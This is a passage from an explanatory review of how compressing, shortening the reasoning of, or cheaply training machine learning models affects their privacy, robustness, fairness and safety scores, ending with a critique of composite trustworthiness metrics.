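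Tests of factual knowledge can also make a compressed model look more capable than it is. A Llama model pruned with Wanda kept 84% of its knowledge score but only 40% of its reasoning score, and its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 76.8% to 19.5%. Part of the cause is that pruning methods usually use a sample of ordinary web text to decide which weights to keep. When von Rad and colleagues used mathematics and science questions instead, a Llama model pruned with another method, SparseGPT, improved from 36.9% to 55% on the same problems. The change did not significantly help quantized models.

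### Compressing a large model or training a small one

A developer who needs a small language model can compress a larger one or train a small one from scratch. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, compared the two approaches and recommend compressing a larger model by quantization. They scored each model on four dimensions and averaged the results. The table gives some of their scores in per cent. The pruned model has lost two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that lets some chips run the model faster.

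| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 51.5 | 48.6 | 60.2 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 65.7 | 27.6 | 62.4 | 49.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 4-bit GPTQ | 78.6 | 40.4 | 67.3 | 69.1 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit GPTQ | 83.9 | 40.2 | 68.1 | 29.2 | 55.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3 | 49.2 | 71.6 | 36.0 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, half pruned | 59.6 | 42.2 | 47.3 | 72.0 | 55.3 |

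The weights of the 4-bit 1.5B model take up about 0.75 gigabytes, less than the 1 gigabyte that the 0.5B model needs at 16 bits. The 4-bit model's average is also about 12 points higher than either small model's in the table. But Lin and colleagues overstate the result when they say that quantized models win on every dimension, since SmolLM2 has the better privacy score.

The 4-bit 7B model averages only 55%, which seems to contradict the recommendation to compress a larger model. Its average is low because of its fairness score, which is just as low at full precision. Without fairness, the averages are 64% for the 7B model, 62% for the 1.5B model, and 52% to 53% for the two small models. The case for compressing a larger model then looks stronger, but the evidence still comes from one family of models.

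The pruned Llama's fairness score is also odd. Pruning cut the ethics score by 22 points and robustness by 24, while fairness doubled to 72%. This gain offset most of the other losses, so the average fell by only about 4 points. The pruned model may have become worse at expressing any preference, including a biased one. Hong and colleagues' finding that quantization can improve fairness should be read with the same caution.

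Lin and colleagues also disagree with Hong and colleagues about 3-bit quantization. Quantizing Qwen2.5-1.5B to 3 bits with GPTQ lowered its average score only from 64.9% to 63.3%, and the 3B model's average hardly changed. The two studies used different models and tests, so neither result establishes a general limit on the number of bits. Quantization may hurt very small models more. AWQ at 4 bits lowered the average of Qwen2.5-0.5B by more than 4 points, but that of the 7B model by less than 1 point.

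After distillation, in which the 3B model trained on the 7B model's answers, its average rose from 54.9% to 56.5%, with small gains on all four dimensions. Lin and colleagues did not train the 3B model on the same data without the 7B model's answers, so the extra training alone may explain the gains.

### Low-rank language models

*Decomposed Trust* extends these tests to low-rank factorization. It used three methods to compress Llama 2 13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters, to 70%, 50% and 30% of its original size. SVD keeps the parts that best reproduce the original matrix, FWSVD gives extra weight to parameters that matter more to the model's predictions, and Basel relearns the importance of each part on the intended task.

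The first test measured how well the models recalled their training data. The evaluators gave each model 200 tokens of text from the Enron emails, a public collection widely used in training, and checked whether it continued with the correct email address. The leak rate is the average of three rates, which are how often the model produced the whole address, the part before the @ sign, and the part after it. In the second test, the evaluators put personal details, such as invented social security numbers, into a conversation and then asked the model for them. They ran this test with no examples, with examples of refusing, and with examples of revealing the details. The table gives leak rates in per cent, and the number after each method is the share of parameters it kept.

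| Model | Training emails | Conversation, no examples | Conversation, examples of refusing | Conversation, examples of revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 13B | 1.91 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 33.5 |
| SVD-70 | 0.11 | 47.3 | 23.6 | 31.5 |
| FWSVD-70 | 0.79 | 26.3 | 13.3 | 34.3 |
| Basel-70 | 0.002 | 42.0 | 21.4 | 30.9 |
| SVD-50 | 0.02 | 56.6 | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| FWSVD-50 | 0.35 | 49.2 | 25.1 | 29.5 |
| Basel-50 | 0.03 | 42.4 | 27.3 | 32.6 |

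Compression reduced the models' recall of the training emails in every case, but they could still copy an address from a conversation and became much more likely to repeat conversation details. When given examples of refusals, SVD-70 refused about as often as the original (49.0% and 49.3%) but leaked conversation details seven times as often. An evaluator who counted only refusals would have missed this change. For a hospital whose assistant handles patients' messages, leaks from conversations are a greater concern than recall of the training emails.

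A low leak rate can also come from a model that answers badly. The uncompressed 7B model leaked on only 0.9% of the prompts with examples of revealing, but it refused only 0.2% of them, so it must have given some other answer to nearly all of them.

Fairness generally declined with compression. The models had to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The original 13B model was 98.0% accurate, and its rates of positive predictions for different groups were almost equal. SVD-70 was 74.8% accurate, with a gap between groups of 2.00, apparently in percentage points. Basel-30 was 40.3% accurate, with a gap of 8.33. Basel-50 had almost no gap and was 75.0% accurate, but a model that predicted $50,000 or less for nearly everyone could produce a similar result, because about three quarters of the people in the full dataset earn that little.

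The ethics results are hard to interpret. The original model classified short scenarios as wrong or not wrong with 46.0% accuracy when given no examples, while eight of the nine compressed models scored below 1%. With examples, the original fell to 1.8% and FWSVD-70 reached 77.1%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so scores near zero probably reflect trouble with the question format more than poor moral judgement. Under jailbreak prompts, six of the nine compressed models refused every request, so they called no immoral act acceptable but also gave no useful answers.

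### When a smaller drop means a worse model

*Decomposed Trust* also reports that compression preserved adversarial robustness and often improved it. The test used sentences altered in ways meant to preserve their meaning, such as by swapping words, and measured

accuracy drop = accuracy on ordinary sentences − accuracy on altered sentences.

A smaller drop in accuracy under attack counts as greater robustness, but a small drop can hide low accuracy, as it can on shifted data. The attack success rate has the same flaw. It is 18% (10/55) for a model that falls from 55% to 45% accuracy and 33% (30/90) for one that falls from 90% to 60%, although the first model gives more wrong answers under attack. Severe compression can produce an excellent score on both measures by leaving the model with almost no correct answers to lose.

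The accuracies used to calculate the drops lead to a different conclusion. The table shows results for SST-2, a set of film-review sentences that the model classifies as positive or negative.

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 13B | 92.9% | 74.1% | 18.8 |
| FWSVD-70 | 90.2% | 74.8% | 15.4 |
| SVD-70 | 89.4% | 72.1% | 17.3 |
| Basel-70 | 78.0% | 74.5% | 3.5 |
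| Basel-50 | 81.7% | 68.2% | 13.5 |
| SVD-50 | 73.0% | 53.4% | 19.6 |
| FWSVD-50 | 62.6% | 32.5% | 30.2 |
| FWSVD-30 | 60.0% | 54.1% | 5.9 |
| Basel-30 | 22.3% | 22.9% | −0.6 |
| SVD-30 | 2.4% | 6.0% | −3.5 |

The three models that kept 70% of their parameters were about as accurate under attack as the original, and most of the others were much less accurate. SVD-30 is too inaccurate to be useful in practice, but it ranks as the most robust by accuracy drop because its accuracy rose from 2.4% to 6.0% under attack.

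*Decomposed Trust* makes compression look more favourable partly because it appears to use the wrong baseline. Its comparison gives the original 13B model 52.0% ordinary accuracy on SST-2 and 26.2% under attack, but elsewhere the paper lists those figures for the same model after fine-tuning on mathematics. Its text gives 92.9% and 74.1% for the model without fine-tuning. The comparison of email leaks has the same problem, listing the original model's rate as 3.99% instead of 1.91%. Against the correct figures, compression still reduces email leaks, but most of the gain in robustness on SST-2 disappears.

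Results on the other two tasks don't support the claim either. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, the original's accuracy fell from 73.8% to 36.3% under attack. All nine compressed models had smaller drops, but none was more than 20.7% accurate under attack. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, seven of the nine did better under attack than the original. This comparison is poor evidence about robustness because the models did worse than guessing among the three possible answers, which would score about 33%. The original scored only 17.9% without an attack and 11.1% under one.

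The altered sentences were also a fixed set from an existing benchmark, so the results don't cover adaptive attacks.

The baseline error also affects the explanation for the lower email leak. *Decomposed Trust* argues that lost capability doesn't explain it, since the compressed models still performed well on these language tasks. But none of them was more than 35.3% accurate on QQP, compared with the correct baseline of 73.8% for the original model. The compressed models may therefore leak less partly because they are less capable.

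*Decomposed Trust* measured how strongly each type of layer influenced the loss on ordinary and altered sentences, to find out which parts of a model should be compressed less. In all four models tested, the influence of the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, changed most between the two. Preserving that layer might make a compressed model more robust, but the paper did not test this.

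### Shorter chains of thought

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Developers shorten these chains to save computation, which changes the model's output and often its weights. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six ways to shorten the chains on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They compared each model after shortening with the original, using the same prompts and settings.

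The widest comparison used Qwen3-8B. L1 uses reinforcement learning to train the model to control the length of its reasoning, and the table shows the stricter of its two versions. BeConcise only adds the words "Be concise." to the model's instructions. TokenSkip removes tokens from the chain of thought. Zeng and colleagues' own DPO variant trains the model on pairs of answers in which the better one is also shorter.

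| Method | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful agent tasks completed (lower is safer) | Accuracy across 29 languages | Recognises unanswerable questions | Average length on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% | 55.5% | 65.9% | 75.8% | 682 tokens |
| L1 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 68.2% | 79.0% | 553 tokens |
| BeConcise | 63.0% | 52.0% | 69.0% | 73.4% | 880 tokens |
| TokenSkip | 65.3% | 54.3% | 60.3% | 75.0% | 500 tokens |
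| DPO variant | 65.0% | 55.4% | 65.6% | 75.0% | 648 tokens |

L1 made the model less safe but better at the other two tasks, while TokenSkip mainly harmed its accuracy across languages. The safety test has 400 harmful requests, so each percentage has a standard error of about 2.4 points. L1's 10-point drop in safety is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the drops of 3 to 4 points for TokenSkip and the DPO variant could be. An automatic judge labeled each response safe or unsafe, and it agreed with human judges in 90% of the 513 cases that Zeng and colleagues checked.

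The DPO variant stayed closest to the original overall, but it shortened responses to harmful requests by only 5%, compared with 19% for L1 and 27% for TokenSkip, so there was less compression to affect the model's behaviour there. On two standard sets of mathematics problems, it shortened the chains by 19.3% without losing accuracy. On two sets of harder competition problems, its chains became slightly longer. Zeng and colleagues note that they cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the carefully chosen answers.

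The side effects also depended on the model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, L1 barely affected safety, which was already poor at 21.5%, but the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. A shortening method's effect on one model is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two possible causes. Training for brevity may overwrite weights that the model needs for refusing harmful requests, or a shorter chain may leave less room to identify a request as harmful. Neither explanation fits BeConcise, which changes no weights and gave longer responses to harmful requests than the original did. Its share of safe responses still fell by almost 6 points. Adding almost any instruction might have had a similar effect, which an evaluator could test by adding a neutral sentence of the same length.

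To weigh quality against length, Zeng and colleagues calculate an efficiency score:

E = (new score / original score)² × √(original length / new length).

A value above 1 counts as a net benefit. This measure can hide a loss, much as an accuracy drop can. One method fine-tuned QwQ-32B-Preview, the largest model in the study, to reason more briefly. The model's safe responses fell from 64.2% to 54.2%, while their average length halved from 1,718 to 847 tokens. The score is 0.71 × 1.42, or about 1.02, so the change counts as a slight benefit despite the drop in safe responses. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting the absolute changes alongside the efficiency score.

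## Do cheaper ways of training cost privacy or robustness?

Some cheaper training methods weaken privacy or robustness, but others don't. Image classifiers that learn from a small, selected set of images, or that start from a public model and need few new images, are easier to fool than equally accurate classifiers trained on more data. They may also leak more about their training data. By contrast, fine-tuning a language model through a small adapter usually leaks less than adjusting all of its weights.

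In *No Free Efficiency*, Liu and colleagues tested three ways to make training more efficient: using only the most valuable data, reusing a pre-trained model, and starting reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning on worked examples.

### Fewer images, same accuracy

Liu and colleagues used the Shapley value to find the most valuable images. A record's Shapley value is the accuracy it adds, averaged over every order in which the records could be added. Suppose a classifier has 50% accuracy with no data, 60% with photograph A, 70% with photograph B and 74% with both. A adds 10 points if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its value is 7. B adds 20 or 14, so its value is 17. The exact calculation requires training a model on every subset of the data, so Liu and colleagues used a fast version based on a classifier that labels each image by its nearest neighbours.

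These values determined which images went into the small and large training sets of the accuracy-matched pairs described earlier. For pre-training, the comparison was between a public model fine-tuned on a few images and an equally accurate model trained from scratch on more. Without this matching, a difference in accuracy could have explained a difference in robustness or leakage.

They ran PGD for 40 steps and counted how many of the 40 versions of each image the model classified correctly. In each pair in the table, the first model took fewer resources to train. The last column gives the true-positive rate of a simple confidence attack at a 0.1% false-positive rate. Swin is a transformer for images.

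| Saving, dataset and network | Training images | Test accuracy | Versions classified correctly | Members found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected data, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1,180 / 5,000 | 48.0% / 48.1% | 1.33 / 3.85 | 0.16% / 0.12% |
| Selected data, CIFAR-10, Swin | 700 / 5,000 | 36.9% / 37.0% | 0.18 / 0.70 | 0.29% / 0.08% |
| Pre-training, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 1,850 / 4,000 | 67.9% / 67.7% | 1.00 / 3.58 | 0.21% / 0.05% |
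| Pre-training, CIFAR-10, Swin | 180 / 28,000 | 74.0% / 73.9% | 0.11 / 3.22 | 0.54% / 0.12% |
| Pre-training, TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 4,700 / 20,000 | 34.9% / 34.9% | 3.64 / 14.03 | 0.75% / 0.13% |

The model that was cheaper to train failed sooner in every pair. However, none of the models had adversarial training, and the CIFAR-10 models were all weak. An average of 3.85 versions out of 40 means at most about 10% of the images can have survived the whole attack.

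The TinyImageNet counts are harder to trust. A model trained on the full dataset correctly classified an average of 36.93 of the 40 versions but only 60% of ordinary images, so the average must exclude some test images. The average is also surprisingly high for a model with no adversarial training. One possible explanation is gradient masking, since a very confident model can leave PGD almost no gradient to follow.

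The evidence on privacy is weaker. Guessing would find 0.1% of members, and several of the rates are close to that. Some also rest on very few images. The 0.16% rate for the selected CIFAR-10 images is about two images out of 1,180, and the 0.54% rate for the pre-trained Swin model is one out of 180. The face-recognition rates of 1.51% and 0.32% are about 13 and 3 photographs out of 830. The TinyImageNet result is more convincing, since 0.75% of 4,700 is about 35 images and guessing would find about 5.

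All these attacks apply one threshold to every record, as the loss attack does, so they could have missed most of the leakage that LiRA would detect in both models of each pair.

The results also don't show that selecting valuable data causes the weakness, because the selected sets were much smaller, which gave each image more influence on the model. Liu and colleagues report that the highest Shapley values go to easy, typical images, whereas Aerni and colleagues found that mislabelled and unusual images were the most exposed. The small set size is therefore a plausible cause of the extra leakage. Testing a randomly chosen set of the same size would help to separate the effect of selection from the effect of size.

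Milder selection did much less harm on CIFAR-10. When Liu and colleagues kept the best 40,000 of 49,000 images, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.4% and the PGD count fell from 18.6 to 17.6. The drop in the PGD count was not much larger than the variation between seeds. On the face photographs, keeping 5,000 of 6,970 halved the PGD count from 3.32 to 1.67 and lowered accuracy by almost 7 points.

Data selection can also make later compression more harmful. When Liu and colleagues removed half of each model's weights without retraining, accuracy fell by 13.9 points for the model trained on 1,180 selected CIFAR-10 images and by 3.2 points for its matched comparison model. A developer who trains on selected data and then prunes the model may lose far more accuracy than separate tests of the two steps would suggest.

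Reusing a public model also helps an attacker copy the finished classifier by querying it, if the attacker starts from the same public model. On CIFAR-10, this attacker's copy was 67.3% accurate when the developer had reused the public model and 65.2% accurate when the developer had trained from scratch. When the attacker started from random weights instead, the copies were 58.1% and 62.6% accurate, respectively.

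### Loss sharpness

Liu and colleagues connect these weaknesses to loss sharpness, which is how much a model's loss rises when its weights change slightly. They measured it with an attack like PGD that alters the weights instead of the image:

S = L(θ + δ) − L(θ),

where δ is the most harmful small change the attack finds. At the bottom of a valley in the loss, the slope is zero and S is at most about ½ρ²λ, where ρ is the size of the change and λ is the curvature in the steepest direction. With ρ = 0.1, a valley with curvature 1 gives 0.005, and one with curvature 100 gives 0.5.

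One proposed explanation is that a small or highly influential dataset gives the optimiser less varied gradients, which steer it into a narrower valley in the loss. Training may also keep raising the model's confidence after it has fitted every training image. If confidence rises more on training images than on new ones, an attacker can use the difference to infer which images were in the training set.

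Sharpness was higher for the cheaper model in every matched pair. It rose from 0.031 to 0.133 for pre-training on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.041 to 0.059 for selected data, a gap not much larger than the standard deviation between seeds. In one of the comparisons with full-data training, however, a face classifier trained on 3,000 selected photographs had lower sharpness than the full-data model (0.130 compared with 0.155), but withstood only 1.27 steps of PGD instead of 3.32.

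Calibration doesn't fully fit the account either, because pre-training on TinyImageNet lowered the expected calibration error from 0.317 to 0.251 but raised leakage. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model trained from scratch was overconfident about all images, which made its training images harder to distinguish from the others. They also point out that TinyImageNet overlaps with the data used for pre-training, so the public model may have already trained on images that the test counts as new.

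Making a model flatter on purpose is a better test of the account. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) does this by training the weights to keep the loss low even after the worst small change to them. Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* that SAM increased leakage. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy rose from 92.3% to 93.1%, but LiRA's true-positive rate at 0.1% FPR also rose, from 8.8% to 12.5%. On CIFAR-100, that rate rose from 27.0% to 31.0%. On EyePacs, a set of retinal photographs, a confidence attack's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 77.1%.

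Kim and colleagues found that SAM memorizes more of the unusual but valid examples, such as tigers in water, which helps it recognise similar animals later. Its confidence on new images also varies less. Ordinary training produces extremely high confidence on some new images, so an attacker mistakes them for members of the training set. With SAM, this happens less often. Flatter models can therefore be both more accurate and less private.

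Sharpness also depends on how the weights are written down, so flatness measures can change while the model's predictions stay the same (*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, 2026). For example, a model that computes a × b × x gives the same answers with a = b = 1 as with a = 10 and b = 0.1, but adding 0.001 to b changes the product ten times as much in the second version. Liu and colleagues' measure uses a fixed radius for each group of weights, so this can affect it too.

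Sharpness may be more useful for predicting what a model forgets. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that flatness protects only against small changes, while an attacker can search further away. Fine-tuning tends to leave the weights near their starting point, so a flat region should help a model retain its skills.

### Simplified reinforcement learning

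In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Developers have usually fine-tuned the model on worked examples first. Many also subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, so that training maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β × log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where r is the reward for answer y to problem x, π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This is called a KL penalty. "Zero RL" skips the fine-tuning on worked examples.

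Liu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a conventionally trained maths model, with two models they describe as zero RL. They ran seven maths tests on each model before and after fine-tuning it on film reviews. The table also shows the effects of 4-bit quantization and of maths problems reworded to mislead the model.

| Test | Instruct | SimpleRL | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average maths score | 56.1 | 53.9 | 53.7 |
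| Same, after fine-tuning on film reviews | 55.2 | 47.5 | 20.8 |
| Same, after 4-bit quantization only | 56.0 | 51.8 | 47.8 |
| Accuracy on reworded problems | 89.3% | 82.0% | 82.3% |
| Jailbreak success | 91.9% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Loss sharpness on school maths problems | 0.06 | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The simplified models did worse on every test, but PRIME fell from 53.7 to 20.8 while SimpleRL lost only about 6 points. SimpleRL was the sharper of the two, so sharpness doesn't explain which model forgot more. At 32 billion parameters, SimpleRL fell from 58.0 to 43.6 and the Instruct model from 61.5 to 58.2. The jailbreak attack already succeeded against the Instruct model more than 90% of the time, so the jailbreak results show little difference in safety.

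The models also differ in several parts of their training setup, which Liu and colleagues partly misdescribe. They say that both simplified models skipped supervised fine-tuning and the KL penalty, but each skipped only one. The developers' page for the PRIME model, *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME*, lists 230,000 supervised fine-tuning examples. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) confirms this stage and reports a KL penalty of zero. SimpleRL skipped supervised fine-tuning, but *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a small KL penalty (β = 0.0001). SimpleRL also started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, while the other two models started from a mathematics version.

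So the model that forgot most had undergone supervised fine-tuning, and the one without it forgot much less. PRIME's collapse might be due to the missing KL penalty, its data or its reward method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they compare whole pipelines and can't attribute the results to any one ingredient. They did not test PRIME's true zero-RL version, which its developers describe in *Eurus-2-7B-PRIME-Zero*. Training one base model with and without each ingredient, over several seeds, would settle the question.

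Skipping supervised fine-tuning can also improve performance. Zeng, Huang and their co-authors used reinforcement learning to train a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. It averaged 49.6 on mathematics tests when they started from the base model, but only 34.0 when they first applied 4,000 steps of general supervised fine-tuning.

Evidence that the simplified models leak more is mixed. An attack based on the probability each model assigns to the reference solution showed more leakage from the Instruct model at low false-positive rates. An attack based on each model's confidence in its own generated answer showed more leakage from SimpleRL. Liu and colleagues trust the confidence attack more because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers without training the model to reproduce a reference solution. This gives reason to expect different kinds of leakage, but the Instruct model may still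 have memorized more text.

A third attack, which uses the least likely 15% of tokens in each solution, identified six of the 339 candidate members (1.77%) for SimpleRL and three (0.89%) for the Instruct model. Liu and colleagues assigned membership by which part of a public dataset a problem came from, which may not match the data each developer used.

### Adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a saving that often improves privacy. It freezes the original weight matrix W₀ and trains two small matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with

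W = W₀ + α × BA,

where α scales the change. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same news articles. Its attack uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model would have guessed wrong. For each one, it measures how much fine-tuning raised or lowered the log-probability of the correct token, then divides the total rise by the total fall. For example, rises of 2 and 1 with a fall of 0.5 give a score of 6, which suggests that the model trained on the text. The table gives the share of training texts the attack identified at a 1% false-positive rate.

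| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 82.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) | 98.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 99.0% | 17.6% |

With LoRA, the attack on GPT-2 performed close to guessing, but LoRA protected the larger models less. Leakage also depends on the data, as the attack identified 46.7% of the training texts when Llama 2 was fine-tuned with LoRA on a different dataset of short news texts. The attack needs the public base model for comparison, and *LoRA-Leak* (2025) also found that access to this model reveals more about the fine-tuning data. An audit that leaves out the base model could therefore make LoRA look safer than it is.

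LoRA also reduces copying from the training data. Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned GPT-2 on scientific papers and checked 1,000 generated texts for plagiarism. When each training text appeared 20 times, more than half of the outputs from full fine-tuning paraphrased the training data, while LoRA's rate stayed near zero. But full fine-tuning also scored highest on the task. Wang and Li trained both methods for ten passes at the same learning rate, so LoRA may have copied less partly because it had learned less.

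*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) addresses this objection by tracking accuracy and memorization throughout training. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, LoRA memorized less than full fine-tuning at similar accuracy, and its best accuracy was slightly higher. Stopping training early also reduced memorization and saved computation. These results concern privacy and don't settle whether LoRA makes a model harder to fool.

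### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation saves computation when the developer uses the small student in place of its teacher. However, the teacher's answers can reveal information about its private training records. If a teacher has memorized a mislabelled photograph, it may give odd probabilities for similar images, and the student learns to copy them. Aerni and colleagues' test of data-free distillation showed that this can happen even when the student trains on synthetic images.

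*Generalizing Trust* (Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews conflicting findings on whether distillation protects the teacher's data. Some studies found that it did, while Jagielski and colleagues showed that students without a formal privacy guarantee can still leak that data. PATE, which has such a guarantee, trains several teachers on separate parts of the private data and adds noise to their combined votes before the student learns from them.

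Weak-to-strong training trains a large model on a small model's labels, which can reduce the need for human labelling. Pawelczyk and colleagues used models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. Even without training for robustness, the strong model did better than its weak teacher on adversarial text and on text in unfamiliar styles. When they gave only the weak model adversarial training, the weak model's accuracy under attack rose from 71% to 78%, and the strong model no longer surpassed it. Giving both models adversarial training restored the strong model's lead, but not when the weak model had 70 million parameters.

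Pawelczyk and colleagues found that privacy did not carry over. They gave each model the beginning of a training email and measured how much of the rest it reproduced.

| Models trained with DP-SGD | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 18% | 45% |
| Weak model only | 14% | 44% |
| Both | 14% | 26% |

The strong model was trained on a separate set of emails that the weak model's privacy guarantee does not cover, so the developer has to protect those emails separately. The figures measure how much of its own training data the strong model memorized, not whether it revealed the weak model's data.

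## Can the measurements be combined into one score?

An evaluator can combine the measurements into one number, and several research groups have published formulas for this. The result depends on choices that can't be derived from the measurements, and a good total can hide a serious failure in one property. A single score is therefore better for ranking protocols that already meet a minimum standard on every property than for deciding whether to accept a protocol.

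### Putting the measurements on one scale

The evaluator first has to convert the measurements to a common scale, and the choice of scale can affect the score as much as the weights do. In the hospitals' earlier comparison, an attacker could identify 0.2% of the training images under protocol P and 1.5% under protocol Q. Subtracting these rates from 100 gives privacy scores of 99.8 and 98.5. Averaging the four rows of that comparison then gives 76.7 for P and 74.6 for Q. Privacy contributes only 0.3 points to P's lead, despite the large difference in exposure. If the evaluator instead gave the better privacy result 100 and the worse one 0, P would lead by almost 27 points. Both averages weight the four rows equally, so equal weights do not make a score neutral.

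### Averages, pillars and expert ratings

Plain averages are common in benchmarks of language models. According to *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (Steinle, 2025), DecodingTrust's leaderboard sorts models by their average over eight dimensions, including toxicity, privacy and fairness. TrustLLM averages results from several datasets into one score for a narrower characteristic. Steinle accepts TrustLLM's use of averages but objects to DecodingTrust's, because users care about some dimensions more than others.

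*A Framework Quantifying Trustworthiness of Supervised Machine and Deep Learning Models* (Huertas Celdran, Kreischer and colleagues, 2023) describes a web application that converts each metric to a score from 1 to 5 and takes a weighted average within each of four "pillars": fairness, explainability, robustness and accountability. A weighted average of the pillars gives the total, and the user chooses the weights. In their test, a classifier of cyberattacks with 85% accuracy scored 3.1, while one with 87% accuracy scored 2.5. About half of the gap came from accountability, which includes how the developer prepared the data and how complete the documentation is, so the total reflects the developer's working habits as well as the model's behaviour. There is no privacy pillar, so a model that exposed all its training records could still get the top score.

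*FederatedTrust* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2023) extends this approach to federated learning. It adds pillars for privacy and for how the federation is run, and by default it takes unweighted averages on a scale from 0 to 1. In one test, nine internet-connected devices jointly trained a detector of network attacks. A new configuration with differential privacy, better-balanced data and a larger network raised the total from 0.57 to 0.68. The total does not show that explainability fell from 0.55 to 0.49.

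Their privacy pillar also scores higher when differential privacy is used at all, whatever the value of ε. In a test on handwritten characters, adding it with ε = 20 helped to raise the pillar from 0.31 to 0.64, even though the pillar's separate measure of how much the guarantee protects people stayed at 0, its lowest value. A guarantee of ε = 20 gives almost no protection, because it allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^20, or about 485 million.

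The FRIES score, which Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues propose in *Benchmarking Trust*, relies on expert judgement. It covers fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety, and safety includes privacy. For each of these five aspects, a rater picks one to three risks, such as adversarial attacks, and gives each risk three marks from 0 to 10. O is higher when the risk is less likely, S when its effects are milder, and D when someone is more likely to detect it. The risk's score is

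∛(O × S × D),

so marks of 7, 4 and 5 give about 5.2. The rater averages the risks within each aspect and then takes a weighted average of the aspects.

Ten machine learning researchers tried the method on three models and three datasets. Their scores often roughly agreed, but their safety scores for YOLO, an object detector, covered nearly the whole scale. Two researchers gave the DukeMTMC dataset an overall score of 5, while others gave it 0. DukeMTMC is a collection of campus camera recordings that was withdrawn because the people in it did not know they were being filmed.

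Rutinowski and colleagues write that a single mark of 0 means that nobody should trust the model as a whole, but their algorithm sets only the affected aspect to 0. With equal weights, a model with 0 for safety and 8 for everything else would score 6.4, higher than the average rating of any of the three models they tested.

### Ratios to the original model

For compressed language models, *LLMCBench* compares each model with its original. Let r be the compressed model's accuracy on adversarially altered sentences divided by the original's, and let t be the same ratio for questions that test truthfulness. The trustworthiness score is

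100 × √((mean of r² + mean of t²) / 2),

where the means cover all the models and datasets tested. A model that compression leaves unchanged scores 100. Quantization, here to 8 bits, scored above 95. Pruning half of the weights scored below 95, with 94.09 for LLM-Pruner, which removes whole structures, and less than 90 for methods that remove scattered weights.

Suppose compression raises a model's robustness ratio to 1.2 and lowers its truthfulness ratio to 0.7. The formula gives √((1.44 + 0.49) / 2), or about 0.98. The model scores 98, well within the range of the quantized models, although it has lost 30% of its truthfulness. The robustness gain may also be small in absolute terms, since a rise in accuracy from 10% to 12% gives a ratio of 1.2.

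*LLMCBench* presents this kind of average as a protection against outliers, but squaring gives the larger ratio more influence. A plain average of 1.2 and 0.7 would be 0.95. Capping each ratio at 1 would prevent gains from making up for losses and lower the formula's result to 0.86. Because gains can offset losses in the published totals, a score of 94 could mean a 6% loss on both measures, or a 10% gain on one and a 25% loss on the other.

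### How the weights pick the winner

Consider three invented protocols, each with a privacy score and a robustness score out of 100.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 90 | 62 | 40 |
| Robustness | 40 | 62 | 90 |
| Weighted sum, 70% privacy | 75 | 62 | 55 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 65 | 62 | 65 |
| Weighted sum, 70% robustness | 55 | 62 | 75 |
| Lower of the two scores | 40 | 62 | 40 |

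Moving the weight from privacy to robustness reverses the whole ranking. The same thing happens with real models. In the DecodingTrust results that Steinle lists, Llama 2 averages 74.7 over the eight dimensions and GPT-4 averages 69.2. When Steinle weights each of the three robustness dimensions at 20% and each of the other five at 8%, GPT-4 leads 71.9 to 69.7.

One way to avoid choosing weights is to report the Pareto frontier, the set of protocols that no other protocol beats. One protocol beats another if it is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. X, Y and Z are on the frontier because switching from any of them to another makes either privacy or robustness worse.

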